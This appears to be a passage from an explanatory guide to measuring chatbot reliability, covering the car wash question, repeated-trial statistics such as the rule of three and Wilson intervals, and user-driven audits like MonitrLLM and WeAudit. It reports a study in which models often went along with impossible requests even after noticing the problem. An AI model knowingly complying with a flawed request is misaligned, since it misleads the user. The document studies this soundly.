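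The overall success rate barely changed with repetition, although Wunderlich says the results got worse. It was 21% on the single try and, adding up his scores, 20% over the 530 later answers. The single try was mostly a poor guide to how individual models did later. Perplexity's Sonar got it right on the single try but then failed all ten repeats, while GLM-4.7 got it wrong at first and then right six times out of ten. A model's reputation wasn't much help either. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an old and lightweight model, got ten out of ten, and the much newer GPT-5.2 got none.

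The survey company Rapidata put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". Only seven models did better. Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten, was about as reliable as the average human. But the 71.5% is the share of people who answered correctly when asked once, so it doesn't measure how consistently each person would answer. Someone who has noticed that the car must come along would presumably say "drive" every time, whereas GPT-5 gave different answers to the same question.

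A count of right answers also leaves out the reasoning. Sonar's answer, "drive", was correct, but the reason it gave was that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes more pollution than a 50-metre drive. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer was to walk, even though it included the point that an automatic wash would need the car.

### What one question can reveal

Wrong answers to one question can suggest a particular weakness, which someone then has to test with new questions. They can't support a broad conclusion about AI, but IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* reports that some people on social media took the wrong answers as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent after all.

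*The Model Says Walk* (2026) describes 142 everyday questions in which a tempting cue, such as a short distance, conflicts with an unstated requirement. Fourteen models answered each question ten times. They averaged 61.5% when an object had to be at the destination, such as a car at a car wash, and between 81.7% and 93.3% on the other kinds of question. In *BrainBench* (2026), which uses different puzzles, models averaged 40% on questions with an unstated physical requirement. The scores from the two papers aren't comparable, but both suggest that models' weakness with unstated requirements extends beyond car washes.

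*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that were impossible to carry out, such as fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The best model avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. The researchers rewrote and selected requests until a strong model failed on them, so this figure doesn't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. More usefully, they found that models often went along with a request even after noticing the problem. GLM-5.1 did so in 86% of the cases where it had recognised the trap. When the researchers removed the distracting details and asked about the underlying fact, models could often supply it.

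Jo, an independent researcher, was testing an interview-coaching program that answered "drive" when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash. Every standalone chatbot said "walk", so Jo tested which of the program's instructions made the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the bare question wrong in all 20 tries. It got 6 of 20 right when told about the user's car and where it was parked, 17 when told to set out the situation, task, action and result in order, and 20 when given all the program's instructions. The model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in the 17 successes, and as getting the person there in the three failures.

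This small pilot tested one model on one question, but it shows how much a verdict can depend on the instructions around a prompt. Marking also caused errors. Jo's first scoring program searched for the words "walk" and "drive", and because most answers discussed both, it passed none of them.

### Why fame spoils the test

A model can answer a famous question correctly without working it out. Perplexity's Sonar Pro scored four out of ten in Wunderlich's test, but in a later session on Opper's website it correctly recommended taking the car. Its explanation referred to the "AI car wash test" and described how models usually fail it. However, in Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, 22 still chose walking and 12 chose driving.

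Once the answer to a test question spreads online, a model's right answer loses more of its value as evidence than a wrong one does. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to be able or unable to handle questions like the car wash question. In this invented example, a model that can handle them answers correctly 95% of the time. A model that can't answers correctly 10% of the time while the question is new, and 80% of the time once the answer is widely available online. While the question is new, a right answer raises the probability that the model is able from 50% to about 90%, and a wrong answer lowers it to about 5%. Once the answer has spread, a right answer raises it only to about 54%, while a wrong answer still lowers it to 20%.

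| Chance that the model can handle such questions | New question | Famous question |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 50% | 50% |
| After a right answer | 90% | 54% |
| After a wrong answer | 5% | 20% |

If a model answers a famous question correctly, the tester learns almost nothing about its reliability, but a wrong answer is still fairly strong evidence of a weakness.

Testers can fix this by keeping the hidden requirement and changing everything else, preferably using their own work. A courier firm could ask for delivery plans and check whether each one gets the parcel, the key and the signed form to the right place. The set should also include questions whose obvious answer is correct. For example, someone who only wants to buy a sponge from the car wash 50 metres away should walk, and a model that has just learned to answer "drive" will get that wrong.

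## How many tries does it take to call a task reliable?

A user learns little from asking even a well-written test question only once, because the same prompt can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. A chatbot usually writes by picking each piece of text at random from several likely options, so two runs can diverge after a few words and reach opposite conclusions. The computing behind the model also adds a little variation. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) tested whether language models can replace human participants in research on how far people rely on AI. It found that the probabilities produced by identical prompts shifted slightly, by at most 1.88 points, depending on how the processing was laid out.

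### What a perfect run can show

Suppose a model gets a kind of task right 95% of the time, and each try is independent. The chance that it gets ten in a row right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If twenty users each ran ten tries, about twelve of them would see no errors and might conclude that the model never fails.

A tester usually needs to reason in the other direction, from a perfect run to the failure rates that could have produced it. After n successes and no failures, the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is

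p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model succeeds on all n tries of a task, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate, p, is close to 3/n for all but very short runs. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher than p, a perfect run would happen less than one time in twenty.

| Successes in a row | Failure rate could still be as high as | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
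| 1 | 95% | no use |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 35 | 8.2% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The number of tries needed depends on how serious a mistake would be. In the earlier example, checking the answers saved the user time if the model failed more than 8.3% of the time. That user needs 35 straight successes before leaving the answers unchecked. Someone who can tolerate a failure rate of at most 1% needs 299, which few people will collect by hand. A single failure raises these requirements to 56 and 473 tries.

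The calculation assumes that the tester counts every try. A model that fails 5% of the time still has a 36% chance of getting twenty in a row right, so a tester who starts again after each failure will soon have a perfect run to report.

### An interval for mixed results

When a test produces some failures, as most do, the tester needs a range of plausible success rates. Many introductory textbooks give the formula p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed share of successes, n is the number of tries, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This formula works badly for small samples. If every try succeeds, the part after the ± is zero, so the formula gives a success rate of exactly 100%, even after only three tries.

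The statistician Edwin Wilson proposed a better interval in 1927:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

It pulls the estimate towards 50%, strongly when n is small and hardly at all when n is large, and it always stays between 0% and 100%. You can calculate it in any spreadsheet.

For The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026), a reporter gave three chatbots 28 English reading questions and 46 mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam and checked their answers against the official key. Claude Opus 5.5, a paid model, got all 74 right. The free version of Perplexity got 71 right and one wrong, and left two unanswered because it could not reliably read a chart and a graph. The free version of ChatGPT got every English question right, but in mathematics it got 32 right and two wrong, and marked 12 answers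 as unconfirmed.

| Result | Share right | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, all questions: 74 of 74 | 100% | 95% to 100% |
| Perplexity, questions it answered: 71 of 72 | 99% | 93% to 99.8% |
| ChatGPT, all mathematics questions: 32 of 46 | 70% | 55% to 81% |
| ChatGPT, leaving out the unconfirmed answers: 32 of 34 | 94% | 81% to 98% |

For Claude, the Wilson interval allows a failure rate of up to 5%, while the rule of three gives 4%. The Wilson interval is a little wider because it accounts for error in both directions.

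The two ChatGPT rows come from the same answers. The first is useful for judging how much of the exam ChatGPT can do, and the second for judging how far to trust an answer that comes without a warning. A tester who chooses between them after seeing the results can make ChatGPT look mediocre or very good.

An interval accounts only for chance in which questions were picked, and it assumes they are a random sample of the tasks that matter. Entrance exam questions are not a random sample of anyone's work. The Korea Times also cautions that settings, timings and tool use differed, so the test does not rank the three products, and its results do not show whether a second run would have gone the same way.

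### Ten prompts, ten times each

Running ten prompts ten times each produces 100 answers, but usually much less information than running 100 different tasks. Suppose the model gets nine of the prompts right every time and the tenth wrong every time. Treating the 100 answers as independent gives a Wilson interval of 83% to 94%, which is too narrow because the 90 extra runs only repeated the first ten results. With n = 10, the interval is 60% to 98%.

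Real results usually fall between these extremes. Survey statisticians deal with the same problem when they interview several people from each household, and their standard correction works here too. If N is the total number of answers, m the number of runs per prompt, and ρ the correlation between answers to the same prompt, the answers are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tasks. When ρ is 0, every run counts in full. When ρ is 1, only the number of prompts counts.

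The invented bookkeeper's 108 error-free attempts, for example, came from only 36 bills. If all 108 were independent, the failure rate would be at most 2.7%. If we count bills instead of attempts, it could be as high as 8.0%, just below the 8.3% threshold. The 9 successes in 12 attempts on bills with a credit came from only four bills, and with n = 4 the interval for the success rate runs from 30% to 95%. "Check every time" is still the right advice for those bills, but the bookkeeper knows very little about how often the model gets them wrong.

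Researchers make the same mistake with people. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* uses results from an earlier study of 50 people, each of whom made many decisions. It cautions that intervals calculated from the number of decisions ignore the links between decisions by the same person. It is sounder to resample whole participants, each with all their decisions, and see how much the result varies. A tester can likewise resample whole prompts, each with all its answers.

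### Right once and right every time

DeepMind's exam allows a rough estimate of ρ for a leading model. Kelly and colleagues measure capability with pass@k (at least one of k tries succeeds) and reliability with pass^k (all k succeed). If a model gets a question right 80% of the time and its tries are independent, pass@4 is 99.8% and pass^4 is 41%. The score for a whole family requires sixteen right answers.

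Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on both measures, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on whole families. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5% on whole families, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. DeepMind ran every question six times without web search, code or added instructions, so the results may not apply to a chatbot that has them.

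Astra's errors, like those of the other leading models, cluster in particular families. If success rates vary between families according to a beta distribution, a common assumption for data of this kind, Astra's two scores imply a ρ of about 0.47. Repeated runs of one question are probably at least as similar as answers to four variants of it. With ρ at 0.47, ten prompts run ten times each provide only as much information as about 19 independent tasks.

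The 92.4% is an estimate from 136 families. Treating each family as one trial gives Wilson intervals of about 87% to 96% for Astra, 73% to 86% for Carbon and 66% to 80% for Fable 5.2. Astra's lead is therefore fairly secure, but the order of Carbon and Fable 5.2 is less certain. Comparing the models family by family could settle that order more precisely, since they all answered the same questions.

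Faisal reports that human raters also missed some of these questions, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt, although DeepMind kept only seed questions that at least three of four raters answered correctly. Astra's single-try score is higher, but as with the car wash poll, single attempts do not show how consistent each person is.

Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* claims that leading models made significant progress over the previous six months, but the way DeepMind chose the questions probably exaggerates it. Each seed question had stumped at least one of the five models on the trial panel, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in May or June 2026. Some of those failures were due to chance, so the same five models would probably do better on a second run without having improved. Newer models have since overtaken all five, but the choice of questions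 still reflects the original five models' mistakes.

### Seven hundred claims, ten times each

Mesut Cicek, a marketing professor at Washington State University, and his colleagues asked ChatGPT to judge whether each of more than 700 scientific claims was true or false in light of earlier research. According to HealthDay (2026), they asked about each claim ten times in identical words. For several claims, ChatGPT answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

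About 80% of the answers were right. A coin toss would get half the claims right, so the researchers corrected for guessing and arrived at (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 60%, which HealthDay calls a low "D". The uncorrected figure shows how often ChatGPT was wrong, which was about one answer in five. The correction also depends on the share of claims that were true, which HealthDay doesn't give. If 80% were true, a program that always answered "true" would score 80% without judging any of them.

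An accuracy of 80% can arise in different ways. If ChatGPT had an 80% chance of being right about every claim, two answers to the same question would conflict 32% of the time and both be wrong 4% of the time, so asking twice would expose most errors. If it were always right about four-fifths of the claims and always wrong about the rest, asking again would expose no errors. Answers about some claims split evenly, so the second possibility can't be the whole explanation. How much asking again helps depends on how many claims got the same wrong answer all ten times, which HealthDay doesn't report.

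HealthDay also doesn't say which version of ChatGPT the researchers used. Its article appeared in March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the 80% is not a measure of current models' error rate. The study's design still applies to newer models. More than 700 claims are enough to estimate average accuracy to within about 3 percentage points, and the ten repeats show which individual answers are unstable.

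### The same questions every day

Fact checkers and data scientists at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity's first report in a planned series, covers 22 questions that range from simple facts to voter identification and asylum support. Staff compared the responses with benchmark answers and scored them on factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on civic matters. A chatbot counted as consistent only if it gave materially the same answer over time and when the question was reworded.

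Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind some of the more sensitive questions. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in only a handful of cases, fewer than the title suggests, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Chatbots also presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it. A chatbot can repeat mistakes like these every day, so a user who asks twice and gets the same answer may still be misinformed.

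A reversal from one day to the next is also weak evidence that the chatbot has changed. Suppose a chatbot has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly on any day. Without any change to the model, it will be wrong one day and right the next in 16% of cases (0.2 × 0.8), or about eleven times in ten weeks of daily testing. To separate chance from change, a tester can ask several times each day. If all five answers on Sunday are wrong and all five on Monday are right, a constant success rate would produce that pattern at most once in 1,024 times. It is then more likely that the company has updated the model or that the chatbot has found different sources.

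The choice of questions matters as much as the number of repeats. A separate analysis by Full Fact (2026), published on 28 August, looked at fake content and false claims then circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and royal quarrels. Multiple models gave misinformation when asked about them, both before and after Full Fact published its own articles on the subject. The better results in the benchmark report may reflect its questions, since rules on voter identification have official sources that a new fake image lacks. The August analysis also predates the leading models in DeepMind's exam, so its findings need retesting before anyone applies them to those models.

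### A protocol for a small group

A small group can run a useful test in a few days. In this invented example, five colleagues at a housing association want to know whether a chatbot can summarise letters from tenants.

1. They sample tasks from real use. They number all the letters from the past three months and draw 40 at random, because the letters they remember are likely to be the odd ones. If they suspect that handwritten letters are harder, they draw a separate sample of those. They also settle the number of letters in advance, starting from the failure rate they could accept. A limit of 8.3% requires at least 35 letters without a failure.

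2. They write the judging rule before they see any answers. A summary fails if it leaves out a deadline, a sum of money or a request, or if it adds anything that isn't in the letter. The rule also covers refusals and answers marked as uncertain. Two people mark each summary separately, without knowing the other's verdict, and the group reports how often they disagreed.

3. They run each letter three times, in a new conversation each time, with the same prompt, model version and settings. They finish within a few days to reduce the risk of an update in the middle of the test. The repeats show whether a failure is occasional or persistent, but more letters would do more to narrow the interval. If ρ is 0.47, 120 attempts are worth about 120 independent tasks when spread over 120 letters, 62 when spread over 40 letters, and 23 when spread over 12.

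4. They record every attempt, including those that broke off or that someone thinks were unfair. An excluded attempt stays in the record with the reason beside it. Mathematicians who test AI on open problems have the same need to log failures, because a success means little to readers who don't know how many attempts preceded it.

5. They report an interval that reflects the number of letters. Suppose the chatbot summarises 37 letters correctly every time, two letters correctly twice out of three, and one letter never. That makes 115 successes in 120 attempts, or 96%. Using n = 120, the Wilson interval would be 91% to 98%, which is too narrow because it treats the repeats as new letters. Using n = 40, it is 85% to 99%, which errs on the wide side because it gives the repeats no weight.

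Given these results, the failure rate could still be as high as 15%, so the group should keep checking the summaries. If all three problem letters mention more than one tenancy, the colleagues have a good guess about where the chatbot fails, but they can't test it on the letters it came from. They need to repeat the test on a new sample of letters that mention more than one tenancy.

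## How do groups pool reports from many users?

A planned test, like the one on tenants' letters, covers only the tasks someone thought to test. People who use a system every day also run into failures that nobody anticipated. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) coined the title phrase to describe how users notice, investigate and publicise these failures. This kind of auditing is looser than a formal audit, because nobody is accountable for a verdict, and it focuses more on social harms such as discrimination than on ordinary mistakes.

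Their 15 cases all predate ChatGPT, but some involve plain errors. A computer engineer noticed that Google Translate translated the Persian for "condolences" as "congratulations" when the phrase was addressed to people of certain countries, such as Lebanon. Other users tried their own examples and found the same error for more countries. Developers can miss mistakes like this even after careful work. Shen and colleagues mention a product team that spent months on gender and racial bias in its image-captioning system, and learned only after release that the system labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

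Shen and colleagues divide users' investigations into four phases, though many stop early. Someone notices a problem, others hear about it, people test possible explanations, and the company may then fix it. The platform affects how well users can work together. Guests who doubted Booking.com's hotel ratings had few ways to talk to one another on the site, so they mostly acted alone. A researcher who had come across the problem as a user later ran a formal audit to get firmer evidence.

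On Twitter, users could see and improve on each other's tests. Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, describe what happened after Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague in September 2020. Twitter's automatic preview kept showing Madland's face, even when he flipped the image. Other users put Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell far apart in one tall picture, so the preview had room for only one of them, and swapped their positions. The preview appeared to favour McConnell either way, so position alone could not explain the choice. Twitter dropped automatic cropping in May 2021.

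Li and colleagues collected 17,984 tweets from this case and three others, and sorted 1,800 of them by hand. Some tweets proposed an explanation, and others supplied evidence for or against one. The rest spread the news, set it in a wider context or expressed outrage. Li and colleagues conclude that spreading the news and expressing outrage seem especially important for getting companies and governments to respond. But they chose four prominent cases, so their sample can't show how often quieter complaints succeed. For a reliability map, the evidence matters more than the outrage, but a thousand people sharing one screenshot still counts as one trial. People also have little reason to post the previews that came out fine, so the number of attempts is unknown.

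In 2022, Lam and colleagues took a more structured approach with end-user audits, in which people without technical training lead an investigation with the help of software. Their tool, IndieLabel, is for auditing a program that classifies text. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) explains that a user labels a small set of examples and the tool predicts how that user would label the rest, much as a film service predicts ratings. This suits questions of judgement, such as whether a comment is offensive. It would be risky for questions of fact, because a user's answers to twenty questions are a poor guide to the right answers to the next thousand, so a map of factual reliability needs results from real use.

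### A report attached to the conversation

*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension of the same name for collecting such results from people who use ChatGPT. After a conversation, the user clicks an icon and fills in a form with five fields: a short description, the purpose, how it went, a link to the conversation and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. The researchers use the link to retrieve the full transcript, so each record contains what the user wanted, what the user and ChatGPT wrote, and how the user judged the outcome. Users need no account and can delete their reports later. The code is public, and other groups can change the questions or adapt the extension to another chatbot.

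In a two-week pilot, 26 students at a university in the north-eastern United States used ChatGPT as they normally would. The researchers asked them to report conversations they found worth reflecting on, good or bad, and encouraged them to send at least one a day. The students had a chance to win one of six $50 gift cards. They sent 206 reports, but twelve had links that no longer worked, which left 194 reports from 25 students.

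Two researchers went through every report, reading the student's purpose and comments before the transcript. They classified the conversations separately and then settled their disagreements. A conversation counted as a failure only if the student's comments or rating indicated that it had not met their goal.

Average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5 even though 23.1% of the conversations failed, because students often gave failed conversations middling ratings. Those conversations averaged 3.02, compared with 4.54 for the others. Only about 12 conversations got a 1 or a 2, so someone who searched only for those ratings would miss at least 33 of the 45 failures.

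| Main problem | Conversations | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT misread the request or answered a different question | 15 | 2.80 |
| The student was dissatisfied, but the reason is unclear | 11 | 3.18 |
| Repeated attempts produced nothing usable | 10 | 2.60 |
| ChatGPT made a false claim or invented a detail | 7 | 3.57 |
| ChatGPT refused or lacked a feature | 1 | 4.00 |
| ChatGPT did not provide adequate sources | 1 | 4.00 |

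Students rated conversations with false claims higher than conversations in which ChatGPT misunderstood them. Ojewale and colleagues suspect that some students noticed only part of the error, and they treat seven as a minimum for this type of failure.

Conversations in which the student sent at least one follow-up prompt failed 30.0% of the time, compared with 12.0% of those with a single prompt. If the conversations were independent, chance alone would rarely produce a gap this wide. The follow-ups may not have caused the failures, though, because a bad first answer gives the user a reason to try again. Some tasks may also both need more prompts and fail more often. Students sent follow-ups in 80% of coding conversations but only 31% of brainstorming ones. Whatever the cause, follow-ups are a reason to take extra care with the answers.

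### What a transcript leaves out

One student sent 16 follow-up prompts and rated the conversation a 4. The transcript looked productive, but the student commented that ChatGPT was "helpful, but wasn't accurate about 10% of the time", and mentioned inaccurate citations. Another student asked for 25 reputable, up-to-date sources and found only four useful. Someone reading that transcript would need to know the research project to tell which of the 25 sources were useful.

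Ojewale and colleagues argue that readers can recognise most of the failures only by reading the transcript and the user's comments together. The examples support this, but the pilot did not measure how many failures a reader would miss without the comments. A second pair of researchers could test this by classifying the same conversations from the transcripts alone. If they were experts and looked up every citation, they might also find errors in conversations that students rated 5. The pilot relied on the students to signal each failure, so it could not count errors they missed.

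### Can the pilot rank tasks?

To show which tasks failed most often, the table gives the counts for every kind of request with at least five conversations, along with 95% Wilson intervals calculated as in the previous section.

| Request | Failures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 2 of 6 | 33% | 10% to 70% |
| Coding | 8 of 25 | 32% | 17% to 52% |
| Information and explanation | 21 of 78 | 27% | 18% to 38% |
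| Writing and editing | 7 of 26 | 27% | 14% to 46% |
| Brainstorming | 2 of 13 | 15% | 4% to 42% |
| Mathematics | 2 of 16 | 13% | 4% to 36% |
| Planning and advice | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |

Ojewale and colleagues report a failure rate of 11.8% for mathematics, which matches 2 failures in 17 conversations, but they list only 16. The correction hardly matters because the intervals for coding and mathematics overlap so much. If the model were equally reliable at both, a gap at least this wide would occur about a quarter of the time. A group would need about 70 conversations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

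Even these intervals are probably too narrow. The 25 students sent an average of nearly eight usable reports each, and reports from the same student, like repeated runs of one prompt, are unlikely to be fully independent. MonitrLLM's anonymous identifiers at least show which reports come from the same person.

Ojewale and colleagues call their comparisons descriptive and present the pilot as a demonstration of the tool. The results can suggest where to test next, but they aren't enough to conclude that mathematics is safer than coding.

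### Who reports, and what they notice

More reports would narrow the intervals but wouldn't remove selection bias, which occurs when the cases people report differ systematically from the cases that occurred. The students chose which conversations to report, so the 23.1% failure rate applies only to those conversations.

The size of the distortion depends on how much likelier people are to report a failure than a success. Let r be this ratio and p the true failure rate. The failure rate among the reports is then

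rp / (rp + 1 − p).

If the students were three times as likely to report a failure as a success, the pilot's 23.1% would correspond to a true failure rate of about 9%. If they were twice as likely, it would be 13%. They may instead have preferred to report impressive successes. If they were half as likely to report a failure as a success, the true rate would be about 38%. The reports can't show which of these is closest.

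Volunteered reports could still rank tasks correctly if r were the same for every task, because the same distortion would apply to all of them. But r probably varies, partly because some errors, such as a program crashing, are much easier to notice than others, such as a false date. Suppose a model fails at 20% of coding tasks and 20% of factual questions. If users report every conversation but notice 90% of the coding failures and only 30% of the false facts, the reports will show failure rates of 18% and 6%. Readers who relied on a map based on these reports would concentrate on checking code, where they would have noticed most of the failures anyway.

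Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding an optional mode that automatically captures a random sample of conversations. Comparing these with the conversations people volunteer would show how much people's choice of what to report distorts the results. Someone would still have to check the answers that users accepted. Suppose a group checked 40 randomly chosen conversations from the pilot's 149 apparent successes and found undetected errors in four. Applying that 10% to all 149 would add about 15 failures to the 45 already known, raising the failure rate among the reports from 23% to 31%.

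### Working on reports together

MonitrLLM's users report individually. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed a process in which users also discuss and check one another's reports. They tested it on Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and asked users to look for bias and other harms.

The process has two connected loops and six activities. In the first loop, called Investigate, users explore different prompts, inspect the images, reflect on what might be wrong and report what they find. In the second, called Deliberate, other people discuss and verify those reflections and reports, and what they say may lead someone to try new prompts.

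The WeAudit website supports most of these steps. It can show users the images from two prompts side by side, examples to help them get started, and the topics that others have already covered. The report form asks users what they observed, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the output would look like if the problem were fixed. That last question would also be useful in a reliability report, because a claimed mistake is easier to check if the reporter has said what the right answer should be.

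Deng and colleagues tried WeAudit with 45 university students, who spent 40 minutes looking for problems and could then use the discussion forum for three weeks. The students submitted 164 reports, about 74% of which compared the results of different prompts. Comparing them sometimes revealed problems that a single set of images did not. One student saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until they appeared beside those for "Indian people", which were noticeably higher in quality.

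Students who looked at more of the examples found and reported more problems per prompt they tried (a correlation of 0.77), but those who viewed many often submitted close variations on them. One student, after seeing a comparison of professional and unprofessional hairstyles, reported on professional and unprofessional headshots. The reports also clustered around familiar subjects. Race and gender made up 69% of the tags for affected groups, even though neglected topics were displayed. An empty area on a map like this may therefore be one that nobody explored.

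Some students preferred commenting to testing. Nine students wrote at least four comments each, and seven of those nine had submitted only one or two reports. Comments can add evidence or explain a disagreement, so a group can benefit from people who don't want to run tests. Students also did work that the reports don't show, trying an average of five sets of prompts for every report they submitted.

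Deng and colleagues hired 84 people online to verify reports of harmful output. On average, about 80% of the verifiers said they could understand why the reporter found the output harmful. This measures how clear and persuasive the reports were, not whether they were correct. In a few cases, the whole research team understood a report that most verifiers did not. Deng and colleagues suggest that these reporters may have belonged to minorities with few members among the verifiers. Majority votes could cause the same problem in a reliability map. For example, ten people who don't speak a regional dialect could outvote a speaker who reports a mistranslation, even though they can't judge the translation.

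Ten industry practitioners who reviewed the results found the reports and discussions useful. But Deng and colleagues did not compare WeAudit with a simpler form or an ordinary forum, so the study can't show how much the two loops improve on either.

### What to leave to AI

Reading and sorting hundreds of reports takes time, and AI can do some of the work. Park and colleagues adapted WeAudit's process and proposed dividing the tasks between people and AI.

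| Activity | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Choose what to test | AI suggests prompts and a person decides |
| Read the answers and decide what to try next | A person |
| Identify failures | AI flags possible failures and a person confirms or rejects them |
| Write the report | AI writes a draft and a person edits it |
| Combine the reports | AI |
| Decide which findings matter | A person |

In a test of the AI assistance, 71 students tried to make a shopping chatbot fail. Each student spent 12 minutes with AI assistance and 12 minutes without it, in varying order. The average share of successful attempts was 4.0% without assistance and 14.2% with it. As in "Beat the Machine", these figures don't measure how often the chatbot fails in ordinary use.

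With assistance, individual students also tried more approaches, an average of 3.3 compared with 2.5, but as a group they had already covered every approach without it. Six students said the AI's suggestions had steered or narrowed their ideas. If everyone in a community uses the same assistant to think of tests, their reports may become more alike, and a diverse group would lose one of its main advantages.

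The rise in successes is also hard to interpret because the students judged whether their own attempts had succeeded. The assistance included a program called the Detector, which flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges. It may have helped students notice real failures, or led them to count harmless answers as failures. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that experts judge the conversations without knowing which involved AI assistance.

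Students generally kept what the AI wrote. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without edits, and their failure category matched the Detector's in 264 of the 275 flagged exchanges. Yet they recorded only 51 successful attempts to produce a failure in the 310 exchanges. Unless the two counts use different standards for failure, the students disagreed with the Detector about whether at least 224 exchanges were failures, even though they usually kept its labels. A group that collected only the labels would greatly overcount failures.

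This is a reason for a small group to have each user record whether the answer was right, and why, before seeing the AI's verdict. The AI could then draft the rest of the report, and someone could check a random sample of drafts against the transcripts. It would also help if the checking model came from a different developer than the model being checked. In Park and colleagues' study, both the shopping chatbot and the Detector ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, which may make some of the same mistakes.

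Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners, who wanted to repeat a successful test after a fix. A report needs to include the versions of the AI assistants, as well as the usual prompts and model version, to make this possible. If the number of reported failures falls after an update, the model may have improved, or the Detector may have changed.

### When the model remembers the user

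Pooling reports is harder when a chatbot adapts to each user. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that testers should examine personalised systems during individual interactions, because a test without any memory of the user may miss what that user experiences. Cha criticises the common assumptions that testers can define harm outside real use, that members of the same demographic group experience harm in the same way, and that harm stays the same over time. For example, a user may at first like food recommendations based on their culture but later see them as stereotyping.

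Cha proposes letting users flag a problem during a conversation and, if they wish, explain it. Users could also see problems that others have described, and adopt, change or reject those descriptions. Cha argues that relying on a chatbot to eventually learn what each user objects to would burden users unequally, because people whose views differ from the system's defaults would have to correct it more often and reveal more about themselves.

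Cha's position paper presents no new data and concerns harms that users feel. Its argument about differing interpretations applies less to factual reliability, because a wrong payment date is wrong whoever reads it. Its point about memory still applies. Cha cites research by Wang, Ho and Koyejo in which personalisation changed a model's behaviour even on standard benchmarks, so two people who report on the same model version may be getting answers shaped by their different histories with it.

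To pool such reports, a group should record whether memory was on and which relevant details the chatbot had stored, leaving out anything private. MonitrLLM's form has no field for this, but a group could add one. Testers can then repeat the prompt several times each with memory on and off. If a chatbot keeps giving a tenant in Scotland the rules for England with memory on, but gives the right rules with it off, an old address in its memory may be the cause. The group could then add a note to the map advising people who have moved to check their stored details before asking about housing rules.

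## What do specialist groups find in their own fields?

A tenant in Scotland who gets the rules for England may never notice, but a Scottish housing adviser would. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, a medical example of this gap, three physicians in the relevant specialty judged each of 100 answers from ChatGPT, and 16 answers were flagged as potentially harmful by at least one of them. Patients rated those 16 just as useful and empathetic as the rest, while physicians scored them significantly lower for correctness, so patient ratings alone would not have revealed the problem.

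Specialists also know which questions people bring to their field, and which missing detail changes the answer.

### Personal finance

In 2026, the British consumer organisation Which? tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. It used search trends to choose 15 common questions, on subjects from pensions to mortgages. Its researchers marked each answer out of 20 for each of five qualities: accuracy, honesty, relevance and usefulness, clarity and context, and ethical responsibility. Gemini came first with 68% overall, followed by Copilot (66%), AI Overviews (63%), and ChatGPT and Perplexity (60% each).

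Each answer could earn partial marks, some of them for presentation, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of the answers were right. Perplexity, for example, scored 68% for clarity and 58% for accuracy. The comments on particular questions are more useful than the scores for deciding what to check.

| Kind of question | What Which? found | Sensible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| How a product works, such as equity release (taking money out of a home's value) | All five tools identified both main types and the risks | Use the answer as background, and get advice before signing |
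| How much a person can borrow for a mortgage | All five asked about salary, but Gemini and AI Overviews did not initially ask about the deposit | Supply the financial details without waiting to be asked |
| Current rates and offers | ChatGPT invented a savings product. Copilot and AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024 | Look up every figure |
| Where to get help | ChatGPT recommended the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists | Confirm that the service exists |
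| Travel insurance, with no country named | ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity included information that was irrelevant in the UK | Name the country |

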